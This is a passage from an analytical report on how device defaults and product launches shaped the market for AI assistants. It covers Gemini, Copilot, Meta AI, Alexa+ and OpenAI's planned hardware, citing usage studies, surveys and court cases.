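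The clearest sign that products mattered came in August 2025, when Google released Nano Banana, a model that creates and edits images. Cohen and colleagues found that Gemini downloads rose 373%, the largest jump for any established assistant at a single launch. A preinstalled app does not need downloading, so most of the people who downloaded Gemini probably sought it out.

Many of them may not have stayed. In September, Google credited Nano Banana with 23 million new users, 9to5Google reported. That was about a tenth of the 250 million monthly users Gemini gained between spring and autumn 2025, though Google gave the number only weeks after the launch, and more people probably came later. A product lead can also be short-lived. In April 2026, Daniel McCarthy, a co-author of the study, said OpenAI had just overtaken Google in image generation, according to *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market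 Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026).

Gemini's monthly users rose by only about 50 million between the July and October announcements, more slowly than in the preceding months, even though Google removed Assistant during that period. The lack of a surge is weak evidence against the claim that the default brought in most users, because most phones had switched to Gemini long before September. The people who had held out until then were unlikely to become enthusiastic Gemini users.

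Comparing Android phones with iPhones is more informative, because iPhones do not come with Gemini. In December 2025, 12.6% of Gemini's daily users, or about 7.6 million people, were on iPhones. Claude had fewer than a million daily users on iPhones, although iPhone users made up a larger share of its audience than of any other major assistant's. Millions of people evidently chose Gemini even though it did not come with their phone, but Google could also promote it to them through Search and Gmail.

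Android had far more Gemini users than its larger number of owners would explain. If Android owners had used Gemini at the same rate as iPhone owners, about 17 million of them would have opened it each day, but about 52 million did. This estimate assumes 2.2 Android owners for every iPhone owner, the ratio in StatCounter's traffic figures. On that assumption, the other 35 million or so, more than half of all Gemini's daily users, would be due to something about Android or its owners.

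The Android default is one possible explanation, and where Android owners live is another. Gemini has many users in India and other large countries where most people use Android, while Claude's users are concentrated in rich countries, especially the United States. An assistant that was popular in India would have mostly Android users even if no phone came with it. A better comparison would measure how fast Gemini grew among iPhone and Android owners in the same country. If it grew equally fast on both, the Android default is unlikely to be the main cause.

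American data offer a partial check, since iPhones account for about 60% of the country's mobile web traffic. Rijo reports estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that Gemini's share of Americans' prompts to seven assistants rose from 17% to 30% between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. If Android owners sent 40% of all prompts and accounted for the whole 13-point gain, Gemini's share of their prompts would have risen by about 33 points in five months. Such a fast rise is unlikely, so some of the growth probably came from iPhones and computers.

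Comscore did not publish its sample sizes or margins of error, so the estimate is rough. Growth outside Android also does not necessarily reflect Gemini's quality, because Google can show Gemini to people who use its Chrome browser. Still, the Android default seems to explain much of Gemini's reach but not all of its growth, and Nano Banana is good evidence that people will install an assistant for something it does well.

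### Whether Gemini took users from ChatGPT

Gemini could grow without taking users from ChatGPT because the number of people using assistants was rising quickly. During the period Cohen and colleagues studied, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%, but its number of daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. If a phone owner who had never tried an assistant found Gemini under the button and began using it, ChatGPT's share would fall even though it had lost no users.

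Cohen and colleagues examined 15 major launches by six of the companies and compared total daily users in the 30 days before and after each one. The total grew every time, by an average of 13.7%. ChatGPT gained users too when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025. Consumer revenue also rose around every launch, by an average of 12%. Total downloads rose around only half of the launches, so some of the growth may have come from people returning to apps they already had.

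Together, Gemini's three launches in the study brought it almost three percentage points of market share. A launch can therefore help the company that makes it even if competitors also keep growing.

The growth does not prove that launches expanded the market. Cohen and colleagues note that companies often released models close together, so the same growth could count toward several launches. Press coverage and seasonal changes may also have brought people in, and a market that is already growing tends to keep growing. ChatGPT's daily users increased by an average of 1.2 million a day in the first quarter of 2025, so any launch that quarter would have coincided with rapid growth, even if it had no effect. To isolate the effect of launches, researchers would have to estimate how much the market would have grown without them.

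The later journal version, *Three Winning AI Strategies* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues), makes a more limited claim, that major launches reward the company behind them "without measurably harming rivals." That finding is consistent with people adding a second assistant while keeping the first. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, similarly links ChatGPT's falling share of American prompts to people trying competing products and adding them to their routines. As with Siri AI, one could not tell from user counts whether those people had moved most of their questions to the new assistant.

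### Why Google can give Gemini away

Gemini's phone app earned less than $40 million a year through the app stores, at 60 cents for each of its 60 million daily users. Google Search and related products brought in $63.35 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, they take in $40 million in less than an hour and a half.

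The app-store figure probably understates what Google earns from Gemini, because people can also pay on the web or as part of a larger Google subscription. Still, the Samsung deal is hard to justify by subscriptions alone. If Google paid Samsung just ten cents a month for each phone, that would be $1.20 a year, twice what an average daily user of Gemini brought in through the app stores, and most people with Gemini on their phone do not use it daily.

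Cohen and colleagues argue that Google accepts Gemini's low revenue because the app protects Search. When someone asks ChatGPT for a nearby restaurant, they don't see Google's advertisements, and Google doesn't learn what they wanted. If Gemini kept 1% of Search's revenue from moving to competitors, it would save Google about $2.5 billion a year at the current rate, more than 60 times the app's revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business of that size to protect or to cover their costs.

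This defense has a weakness, because Google also loses advertising revenue when someone asks a question in the Gemini app, which has no advertisements, instead of in Google Search. According to an internal memo from 2024 that came up in the same court hearings, Google was not yet losing search traffic, but the loss was "inevitable." Google's head of advertising wanted advertisements in Gemini as soon as possible. Sissie Hsiao, who then ran Gemini, testified that Google had seen no such loss so far and that much would depend on whether assistants became good at helping people shop.

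OpenAI now also uses advertisements in ChatGPT to pay for free users. By May 2026, about 17% of ChatGPT's daily users saw them, InternetUA reports from Sensor Tower's data. McCarthy thinks people underestimate how much OpenAI could earn from its hundreds of millions of free users. Google is therefore not the only company that can offer a free assistant, but it can wait longer for it to make money.

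On October 9, 2026, Google also limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they had before, according to Rijo. Consumers who want the stronger Gemini 4 Argon need a paid plan. Google did not explain the cut, but running large models for a billion people is expensive even for a company with Google's income. An Android owner who presses the button without paying therefore gets a weaker assistant than Google's best, so a competitor with a better free product has a chance to win them over.

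## Copilot, Meta AI and Alexa: what a large installed base achieved

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of millions of customers before ChatGPT existed, but none controls a phone's operating system. Microsoft put its assistant on PCs, Meta put one in its social apps and Amazon built one into a speaker. Many people tried these assistants, but few came to rely on them. In June 2026, 35% of the American assistant users Zou surveyed had used Copilot in the past month, but only 4% used it as their main assistant. For Meta AI, the figures were 21% and less than 1%.

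### Copilot in Windows

Windows has more than a billion users, according to Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026). In 2023 Microsoft put a Copilot button on the taskbar. The next year, new PCs started coming with a Copilot key, usually in place of the right-hand Control key or the menu key. Microsoft also added Copilot buttons to its Edge browser, to Word and Excel, and to small programs such as Notepad.

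Microsoft had tried something similar with Cortana, the assistant it put on the Windows 10 taskbar in 2015. It retired the app in 2023. In Android Central's 2021 article *Why Google Assistant and Alexa have an unbeatable lead on Siri*, Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said Microsoft had failed with Cortana, while Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called it a success among businesses. The article also recalls that when Samsung gave its phones a button for Bixby, many owners installed apps that made the button open Google Assistant.

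No public data show how many people use Copilot in Windows, but broader counts set an upper limit. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2025 that the company's Copilots had 150 million monthly users in total, including users of the versions for programmers and businesses. Even if all of them used Windows, they would make up at most 15% of Windows users. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month.

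Copilot did worse on the web and on phones. It received 1.1% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2026, down from 1.5% a year earlier, while ChatGPT received 64.5%, according to Similarweb figures in Windows Latest's *Copilot on Windows 11* (2026). Copilot's consumer phone app fell from 1.1 million daily users in the United States in March 2026 to 181,000 in July, a drop of 84%, according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). These figures don't count people who press the Copilot key on a PC, but they suggest that few people sought out Copilot where Windows did not put it in front of them.

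Zou's survey is a better guide because it counts people however they reached Copilot. In the survey, 34% of respondents had used Claude, which comes with no device, and almost the same share had used Copilot. Windows may have helped Copilot reach that many people, but only 12% of its users had made it their main assistant, compared with 21% of Claude's and 68% of ChatGPT's.

One likely reason is that a button saves less effort on a PC than on a phone. Someone at a PC usually has a browser open already, and ChatGPT works in a tab without installation, so the Copilot key saves only a second or two. On a phone, the side button helps someone who is walking or cooking and does not want to find an app.

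Microsoft was also late. The taskbar button arrived about ten months after ChatGPT, when many of the people most interested in assistants had already formed a habit. And many questions come up away from the desk, where Microsoft has no such button.

### Copilot at work

Most people who pay for an assistant choose it themselves, but Copilot is an exception. In Zou's survey, 20% of its users had a paid plan from an employer or school and 8% paid for one personally, compared with 7% and 25% of ChatGPT users. Copilot was also about twice as likely to be someone's main assistant for work tasks as for personal advice or companionship.

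For these people, the employer influences the choice of assistant more than the device does. A company that already buys Word, Excel and Outlook from Microsoft can add Copilot to the same contract and keep the same controls over its files. An employee may use Copilot at work because it is the approved tool, and ask ChatGPT for a recipe on the way home. A survey that asks people to name one main assistant would record this person as a ChatGPT user.

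Even at work, bundling has had limited success. Fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot, and far fewer return to it weekly, according to *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026). The first figure partly reflects price. When Microsoft launched the full version for businesses, it charged $30 per person per month on top of the Office subscription, so an employer might decline it whatever its employees want. Price is a weaker explanation for the low weekly use, because employees who already have a paid plan pay nothing extra to use it.

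In 2026 Microsoft reduced Copilot's presence in Windows. In March it promised to remove "unnecessary Copilot entry points". By May it had removed the "Ask Copilot" button from Photos and the Snipping Tool screenshot app, and had replaced Notepad's Copilot icon with a label reading "Writing Tools". In July, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026) described these changes as part of a move toward more useful and more deliberate AI features. Microsoft would have had little reason to remove the buttons if it had found that they were winning loyal users.

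Microsoft also stopped treating consumers as a separate audience. In August it merged the consumer phone app into the business one, Apptopia reports. In September it released a single desktop app for chat, programming and *agents*, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features*). Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, called the change a strategic reset.

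Microsoft is still trying to reach people through Windows, however. In July it was advertising the Copilot key as a button that could "fix everything", to some ridicule (Allan, 2026, *Microsoft suggests Copilot button can 'fix everything' and has 'main character energy'*). In November it showed Copilot diagnosing a fault on a PC after a user complained that Outlook.com wasn't working. The feature will run only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models (Allan, 2026, *Hey Copilot, Outlook.com isn't working. Can you fix that?*). ChatGPT's website can suggest fixes but cannot inspect the computer's settings. Diagnosing faults is a better use of Microsoft's control over Windows than another chat button, although most people need a repair only occasionally.

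### Meta AI in social apps and glasses

Meta reaches more people than Microsoft. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Messenger, Instagram or WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). In 2024 Meta began putting Meta AI in the search bars of these apps. It also added a button to WhatsApp that opens a chat with the assistant. Users didn't have to install anything, and the assistant was the same on iPhones and Android phones. Meta's installed base consists of accounts more than devices, so it is a test of prominent placement without control of the phone.

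The placement brought in many occasional users. Meta said in October 2025 that more than a billion people used Meta AI each month, according to TheFly's *Meta says capital expenditures dollar growth will be notably larger in FY26*. That is about 28% of the 3.5 billion people who used its apps daily at the time. In Zou's survey, 20.5% of Americans had used Meta AI, which is close enough to make Meta's count plausible. But only about 3% of those users made it their main assistant, a quarter of Copilot's rate.

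People usually open WhatsApp to talk to another person. They may ask Meta AI to settle an argument in a group chat, or get an answer from it when they were searching for a friend's name. Both would count as use, but neither replaces a visit to ChatGPT. Meta AI also cannot search a person's past conversations with friends and family, as Siri AI can search messages on an iPhone. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta cannot read them, and the assistant can read only what people choose to share with it.

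Meta AI also has its own phone app. Its monthly users in the United States rose 435% in a year, the fastest growth of any assistant in the Similarweb report covered by The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Apptopia estimates that the app passed Gemini's in August 2026, with 17.7% of daily US chatbot app users against 17.2%. Apptopia warns that this does not make Meta AI more popular than Gemini, which people also reach in many other ways.

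The same data suggest that people used the Meta AI app lightly. They spent far less time in it than users of competing apps did, and its *churn rate*, the share of users who stop using an app over a given period, had risen to 53%. Some may not have opened it for the assistant, because the app also shows a feed of AI-made videos called Vibes, and owners of Meta's smart glasses use it to set up the glasses and transfer photos.

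The glasses are the one case where Meta controls the device. They have cameras, microphones and small speakers, and saying "Hey Meta" opens Meta AI, which can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. It had planned to reach 10 million a year from 2026, according to Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings*.

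Those sales are high for a new kind of device, but Meta's apps have several hundred daily users for every pair of glasses sold in 2025. Little is known about how often wearers use the assistant. According to Belcourt's automated summary of Meta's earnings call, the number of daily glasses users tripled in the year to early 2026. Sales grew about as fast, which suggests that buyers keep wearing the glasses. But a daily user may be taking photos or listening to music, and Meta does not report questions to the assistant separately.

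### Muse, Meta's newer assistant

In late summer 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can do tasks such as shopping. Unlike the Meta AI button in WhatsApp, Muse requires people to set up an account. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had done so by October 21. *Meta财报带来惊喜* (2026), from the Chinese news service 财联社, reports that about a quarter of them used it every day.

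Muse gained ten million accounts in about six weeks, which is a lot for most companies but small relative to the audience Meta could advertise it to. About 205 million people in the two countries used Facebook on an average day at the end of 2023, when Meta last published the figure. Ten million is roughly one-twentieth of that number. If a quarter of account holders used Muse daily, it had about 2.5 million daily users.

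That share, a quarter of everyone who signed up, compares well with Gemini's stickiness of 17% in December 2025, particularly because it counts people who tried Muse once and left. But new products attract enthusiasts, and some of these users were still in their first week. Zuckerberg said that people who had used Muse for longer were more likely to keep using it, but that would be true of almost any app, since those who dislike it leave early.

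Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use and that more than a quarter of users had bought something through Muse, spending over $200 on average. If that refers to all 10 million accounts, people bought at least $500 million worth of goods in about the first six weeks. This is some of the best evidence so far that consumers will let an assistant do more than answer questions. It counts against the view Thompson expressed when discussing Siri, that most people want little more than answers, although Muse's first users may be unusually willing to try new things.

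Muse is expensive to run. Zuckerberg expects it to run ten times more efficiently within a year, and he said it could become very profitable within a few years if such gains continued. Meanwhile, Meta can use its advertising income to pay for Muse, much as Google does for Gemini.

### The dispute over rival chatbots on WhatsApp

For a time, people could also talk to other companies' assistants on WhatsApp. They could add ChatGPT's phone number to their contacts and send it questions. OpenAI and smaller companies offered their assistants through the WhatsApp for Business API, which lets a business connect its own software to WhatsApp.

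On October 15, 2025, Meta announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp, which took effect three months later for existing ones. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about its flights. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from WhatsApp in January 2026, after saying that more than 50 million people had used it there. Microsoft also withdrew Copilot.

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had put Meta AI into WhatsApp. It expanded the case to cover the ban and ordered interim measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 after complaints from the French company Agentik, a Spanish competitor and the developer of an assistant called Poke, GDN Online reports.

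In March 2026 Meta let other assistants back in for a fee. The Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, according to Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that applied before the ban. It gave its reasons in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026):

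- WhatsApp appeared to give Meta a dominant position in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area.
- Meta appeared to have abused that position by refusing access to an interface it had built for outside companies and had previously left open to them.
- The fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban.
- The market for assistants was developing so fast that waiting for a final decision could cause serious and irreparable harm.

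The word "appeared" matters because an interim order requires less proof than a final decision. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Ribera said in remarks published by the European Commission (2026) that she hoped to finish before then.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free a service that ordinary businesses pay for. Meta also argued that competitors did not need WhatsApp, that chatbots strained its systems and that the fee had restored access. The Commission rejected these arguments in its full decision, published in October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

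In *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, the law firm Steptoe expects much to depend on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to other assistants or merely attractive. It also notes that in 2001 an EU court suspended a similar interim order against the data company IMS Health, within months of the Commission issuing it.

ChatGPT did not need WhatsApp. The 50 million people who had tried it there equaled only about 6% of its weekly users in October 2025, and its total audience kept growing after it left. A small company has more to lose, because people may be willing to message an unfamiliar assistant in an app they already have, but not to install another app for it. By closing WhatsApp to other companies' assistants, Meta could do more to stop new ones from becoming known than to take users from established ones, much as Apple's own products discouraged newcomers more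 than they drove out existing apps.

Not many people in Zou's US survey, conducted a few months after the ban, used Meta AI as their main assistant. But Americans use WhatsApp less than Europeans, Indians or Brazilians do, so the survey is weak evidence of what happened where the ban mattered most.

### Alexa and the Echo speaker

Amazon had no popular phone of its own to put Alexa on. Its Fire Phone launched in 2014 and failed within months, and the company wrote off $170 million. That November it released the Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to Alexa. It later added smaller, cheaper models, including a $50 Echo Dot in 2016 that it often sold for much less. By early 2025, Amazon counted 600 million Alexa devices.

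According to Android Central, Alexa was no more intelligent than Siri at launch and succeeded because of its device. iPhone owners could ignore Siri and use the touchscreen, but the first Echo had no screen, so its owners had to learn to speak to it. Their requests helped Amazon improve Alexa's understanding of speech. Jitesh Ubrani of the research firm IDC told Android Central that very low prices made Alexa's growth possible. Amazon also persuaded manufacturers of lamps, locks and thermostats to make their products work with Alexa.

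The article concluded in 2021 that Amazon and Google had a lead nobody else could overcome, because no other company could afford to sell so many speakers cheaply or collect so much data. ChatGPT appeared about a year later. Amazon's speakers remained in people's homes, but they did little to protect Amazon from a product that answered questions Alexa couldn't. BlackBerry had the same problem when the iPhone made email one app among many.

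The speakers were expensive for Amazon. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the company's devices business, which also includes Kindle readers and Fire TV, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had expected to recover the money from device owners' later spending on shopping, subscriptions and other purchases. Internally, it credited each device with some of that spending, which made the losses look easier to justify.

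Owners mostly used Alexa for things that earned Amazon little. According to internal documents Bloomberg described in 2021, the most common requests were to play music, set a timer and turn on lights. In some years, between 15% and 25% of new users had stopped using Alexa by their second week. The Information reported in 2018 that only about 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and most of those buyers had not done so again.

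A speaker is poorly suited to shopping, because few people want to hear a list of twelve kettles read aloud. Many tasks that people now give to ChatGPT also need a screen, such as writing a cover letter or comparing three phone contracts. Alexa's narrow use may therefore be due as much to the limits of the Echo speaker as to those of the assistant.

Within those limits, the device did decide the assistant. Echo owners ask Alexa to set a kitchen timer because no other assistant answers on the Echo. But Alexa's success with timers did not spread to other tasks, and people kept using different assistants in different places.

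### Alexa+ and the Prime bundle

Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on modern AI models, in February 2025. It can hold a conversation, remember preferences and carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. Amazon priced it at $19.99 a month but included it in Prime, its delivery and video subscription, which cost less, at $14.99 a month in the United States.

The separate price seems intended mainly to make Prime look more valuable. The number of people with Alexa+ is a poor measure of demand, because most of them already had Prime for other reasons. A better measure would be how many people join or keep Prime because of Alexa+, but Amazon has not published that number.

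Amazon released Alexa+ gradually. More than a million people had access by June 2025, and in February 2026 Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States. People without Prime could use a limited version for free on a website or in the Alexa app. Amazon had also begun moving Prime members' speakers to Alexa+ automatically, although owners could ask to return to the old version. Google replaced Assistant with Gemini in much the same way but eventually removed the option to go back.

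Early results for Alexa+ were encouraging but hard to interpret. Amazon said in January 2026 that people with Alexa+ had two to three times as many conversations with it as with the old Alexa, but did not say how many that was. If an owner went from two a day to five, Alexa would still be a long way from replacing ChatGPT. The first people to get Alexa+ had asked for it, so they were probably keener than the average Echo owner.

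Alexa+ had reliability problems at first. Kevin Roose of The New York Times tested it in the summer of 2025 and found it better at conversation than the old Alexa but worse at some simple jobs, such as canceling an alarm. Some Android owners made the same complaint about Gemini. A company that upgrades a default assistant risks annoying people who were satisfied with the old one, while people who want a more capable assistant may already have one on their phones.

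### Whether these assistants were simply weaker

Defenders of the device argument can reply that Copilot, Meta AI and Alexa were worse than ChatGPT, so their low use does not contradict a claim about equally good assistants. This reply is convincing for some of the three assistants but not all.

This reply works well for the old Alexa after 2022. Alexa could not draft a letter or discuss a medical test result, so people who wanted these things had to go elsewhere. But the reply does not explain why people used Alexa so narrowly before ChatGPT, when it was among the best assistants available. The speaker itself is a better explanation for that period. Alexa+ is a fairer test, because Amazon built it partly on Anthropic's Claude models, but it has been widely available only since February 2026. The most useful evidence would be whether Echo owners now ask the assistants on their phones fewer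 questions.

The reply also applied to Meta AI, at least until recently. In October 2026 Zuckerberg described Muse Wonder, a model Meta had released that month, as the company's "first frontier model", according to Veiga, which implies that Meta's earlier models were behind the best ones. Zou's survey took place four months before that release, so it measured an assistant that Meta itself did not rank among the best. But a model behind the best can still be good enough to suggest a recipe or translate a menu. If Meta AI is still almost nobody's main assistant a year after the new model's release, its quality will be a much less convincing explanation.

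Copilot is the hardest case for the reply, because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models. Its free chatbot, then called Bing Chat, ran on GPT-4 from early 2023, while people who used ChatGPT for free had only the older GPT-3.5 until May 2024. For more than a year, a Windows user could get a stronger model from Microsoft without paying, yet ChatGPT remained far more popular. According to *What is Copilot?* (Vivek, 2025), a guide updated in July 2026, Copilot's work features ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month.

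A good model does not guarantee a good product. After Bing Chat gave some users strange and hostile answers, Microsoft at first limited it to five questions per conversation. Vivek's guide explains how Copilot's many versions fit together, which suggests that people might struggle to know what they are getting. In Zou's survey, 61% of people who ranked both ChatGPT and Copilot for trust placed ChatGPT higher, and 57% of those who ranked both Gemini and Copilot placed Gemini higher. These rankings don't measure quality, and some of these people may have disliked Microsoft more than its assistant.

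People may also have thought Copilot was worse than it was, just as many Google users underestimated Bing until Allcott and colleagues paid them to use it for two weeks. The Copilot key gets people to try the assistant once, but a single try in Notepad gives them much less experience with it than two weeks of regular use would. Microsoft could have tested this by paying a random group of Windows users to rely on Copilot for two weeks and then letting them choose an assistant.

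Copilot comes closer than Meta AI or the old Alexa to testing whether default placement wins users when assistants are equally capable. Being the default in Windows did not win many people over. This result applies most directly to PCs, where people can easily open ChatGPT in a browser tab.

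## OpenAI and ByteDance: assistant makers with devices of their own

ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without its own device or operating system, so it is the best evidence that an assistant can succeed as an app. Yet OpenAI has spent about $6.5 billion on a hardware company and is developing several devices. In China, ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the assistant Doubao, already has a phone on sale that Doubao can operate. Both companies evidently think an ordinary app can't do everything they want an assistant to do.

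### Why OpenAI wants a device

Tony Fadell, who led iPod development at Apple and later founded the thermostat maker Nest, offered one explanation in November 2026. An assistant gives better answers when it knows more about the user's situation. An iPhone collects much of that information, but Fadell says Apple's privacy rules keep it from OpenAI. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that OpenAI therefore has to "recreate the GPS, the microphones, the speakers, the cameras".

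Fadell expects OpenAI to make a companion device, in effect a smartphone without a screen. It would send what it senses through the owner's phone to AI agents on OpenAI's servers or in an app. He also thinks OpenAI wants to run simple tasks on hardware in people's homes and pockets, which would cost it less than using servers. Apple, he thinks, may not allow this on iPhones.

His account overstates Apple's restrictions on sensors. With the owner's permission, the ChatGPT app can use an iPhone's camera, microphone and location, so someone can point the phone at a leaking tap and ask how to fix it. But iOS stops an app from using the camera once the owner leaves the app, while a separate device on the kitchen counter could keep its camera on all day.

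A companion device would still not give OpenAI the text messages and screen content that iOS blocks it from reading. A speaker with a camera might detect that the table is set for six, but it could not read the texts two guests just sent to cancel. OpenAI would need control of the phone's operating system to read those texts without the owner's help.

OpenAI's executives have made that case themselves. Richard Ho, a hardware executive at the company, said at Stanford that phones were not designed for agents, because people open an app, do one thing and close it. According to *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026), he argued that an agent needs full permissions from the operating system to detect what its user is doing at any moment. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was time to rethink how operating systems and user interfaces work.

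A device would also free OpenAI from depending on Apple and Google for the side button. That probably matters less than it sounds, because defaults most influence people with no favorite assistant, and they are unlikely to buy a device from the maker of ChatGPT. Most buyers will already use ChatGPT, so the hardware makes more sense as a way to do more for existing users than as a way to win new ones.

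### What OpenAI plans to sell

OpenAI has announced much less than the press has reported. In May 2025 it said it would buy io Products, a start-up that Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer, had founded with three other Apple veterans. Ive did not become an employee, but he has final approval over most design decisions, according to 雷科技's *OpenAI首款硬件不是手机！果链深度参与，苹果烙印满满？* (2026). The hardware team has grown from about 55 people at io to more than 400. OpenAI told a court in October 2026 that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said the company would present the first device in the second half of 2026 and start selling it in early 2027.

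Everything else about the first device comes from unnamed sources and suppliers. They describe a portable, doughnut-shaped speaker without a screen, about the size of an ice hockey puck. They say it has microphones, a camera, other sensors, indicator lights and moving parts, so it can respond with more than its voice. Earlier reports put the price at $200 to $300, but Bloomberg now expects more than $300. In late November Edwards wrote that it was still not obvious what the device would look like or do.

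The camera would be the main difference from Amazon's Echo, which has only microphones. 张 argues that a speaker like the Echo has to wait for a command because it can't see what is happening in the room. A speaker with a camera might offer help at a useful moment, for instance when someone has the flour out and the recipe calls for an hour of rising. It might also interrupt at the wrong moment, and its owner has to accept an always-on camera at home.

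The phone is less certain. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, first described it in April 2026. He argued that only a phone captures a person's location, activity and communications as they happen, and that OpenAI must control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent. In November, Chinese newspapers reported that FIH Mobile, a subsidiary of the iPhone manufacturer Foxconn, had won the order to assemble the phone. Neither company has confirmed this (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's first smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer*), and Kuo had earlier named a different company as the only manufacturer. Forecasts of the launch date have moved from 2028 to early 2027, and then to late 2027 or 2028.

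Kuo thinks OpenAI could ship 30 million phones in 2027 and 2028 combined if development goes well. That would be a lot for a newcomer, but enough for only 2.5% of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT every week. Nearly all of them would still use it on another company's device, so OpenAI can't neglect the app.

Nobody has reported which operating system the phone will run. Android would give it apps from the first day, but OpenAI would have to accept Google's terms to include the Play Store. A new system would let OpenAI design everything around ChatGPT, but it would face the shortage of apps that ruined Windows Phone. Even if an assistant made apps unnecessary, as OpenAI may hope, banks, taxi companies and restaurants would still have to let it use their services.

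### Apple's lawsuit

Apple sued OpenAI in a federal court in California on July 10, 2026. The other defendants are io and two former Apple employees, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. One of the two is now OpenAI's hardware chief. Apple alleges that the defendants conspired to obtain confidential information about its designs, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees. OpenAI denies this and argues that Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft to discourage its staff from leaving.

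Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026) reports that Apple asked in August for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is in progress. At a hearing on October 14, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant one barring the use of Apple's proprietary information. He was more doubtful about Apple's demand to inspect every device and file store that holds its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". Bloomberg's account of the hearing is in Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026).

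The same day, OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information during the case, according to Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, adds that OpenAI will copy the contents of 14 employees' devices as evidence. OpenAI also alleged that an employee who went back to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this.

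Two weeks later, Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over more information about its recruitment and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). None of these early steps settles whether OpenAI took any secrets.

张 warned in July that an injunction could stop OpenAI from releasing hardware at all. The order Davila described in October is much narrower, because OpenAI could still sell a device that uses none of Apple's secrets. The order could cause delays if a part or process turned out to depend on a secret. For example, Apple's complaint mentions a technique for finishing metal surfaces, and replacing such a technique shortly before production could take months. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thinks the suit is already slowing OpenAI down, because Apple's engineers are afraid to go to interviews and suppliers have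 become more cautious.

### Two AI gadgets that people gave up

The lawsuit may affect when OpenAI can sell a device, but whether people would buy one is a bigger uncertainty. Two start-ups tried to sell AI gadgets in April 2024, and neither found lasting demand.

Humane, founded by two former Apple employees, sold the AI Pin, a small computer that people attached to their clothes with a magnet. They spoke to it, and it answered aloud or projected text onto their palm with a laser. The pin had its own phone number and could not run the apps on the owner's phone. It cost $699 plus $24 a month. Reviewers found it slow, prone to overheating and often wrong. Between May and August 2024, buyers returned more pins than Humane sold, according to internal data obtained by The Verge. In February 2025, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million. Ten days later, Humane turned off its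 servers, and the pins lost nearly all their functions.

Rabbit's R1 was a small orange handset that cost $199 with no subscription. Rabbit promised that the device would operate apps for its owner, but at launch it worked with only four services: Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney. Android Authority then showed that the R1's software could run as an app on an ordinary Android phone. Rabbit sold about 100,000 devices, but that September the press reported about 5,000 daily users. Even if the true number was four times as high, 80% of the devices went unused on a typical day.

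Better models have since fixed many of the wrong answers, but they don't change the fact that buyers still had to carry a phone, which did nearly everything the gadget did. OpenAI's speaker partly avoids this comparison because it will stay mostly at home and can start with everything ChatGPT has already stored about its owner. But it still has to do something worth $300 that the free app cannot. If owners use it mainly for timers and music, as they used the Echo, it will be an expensive way for OpenAI to handle the requests that matter least to the company.

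### How the Doubao phone worked

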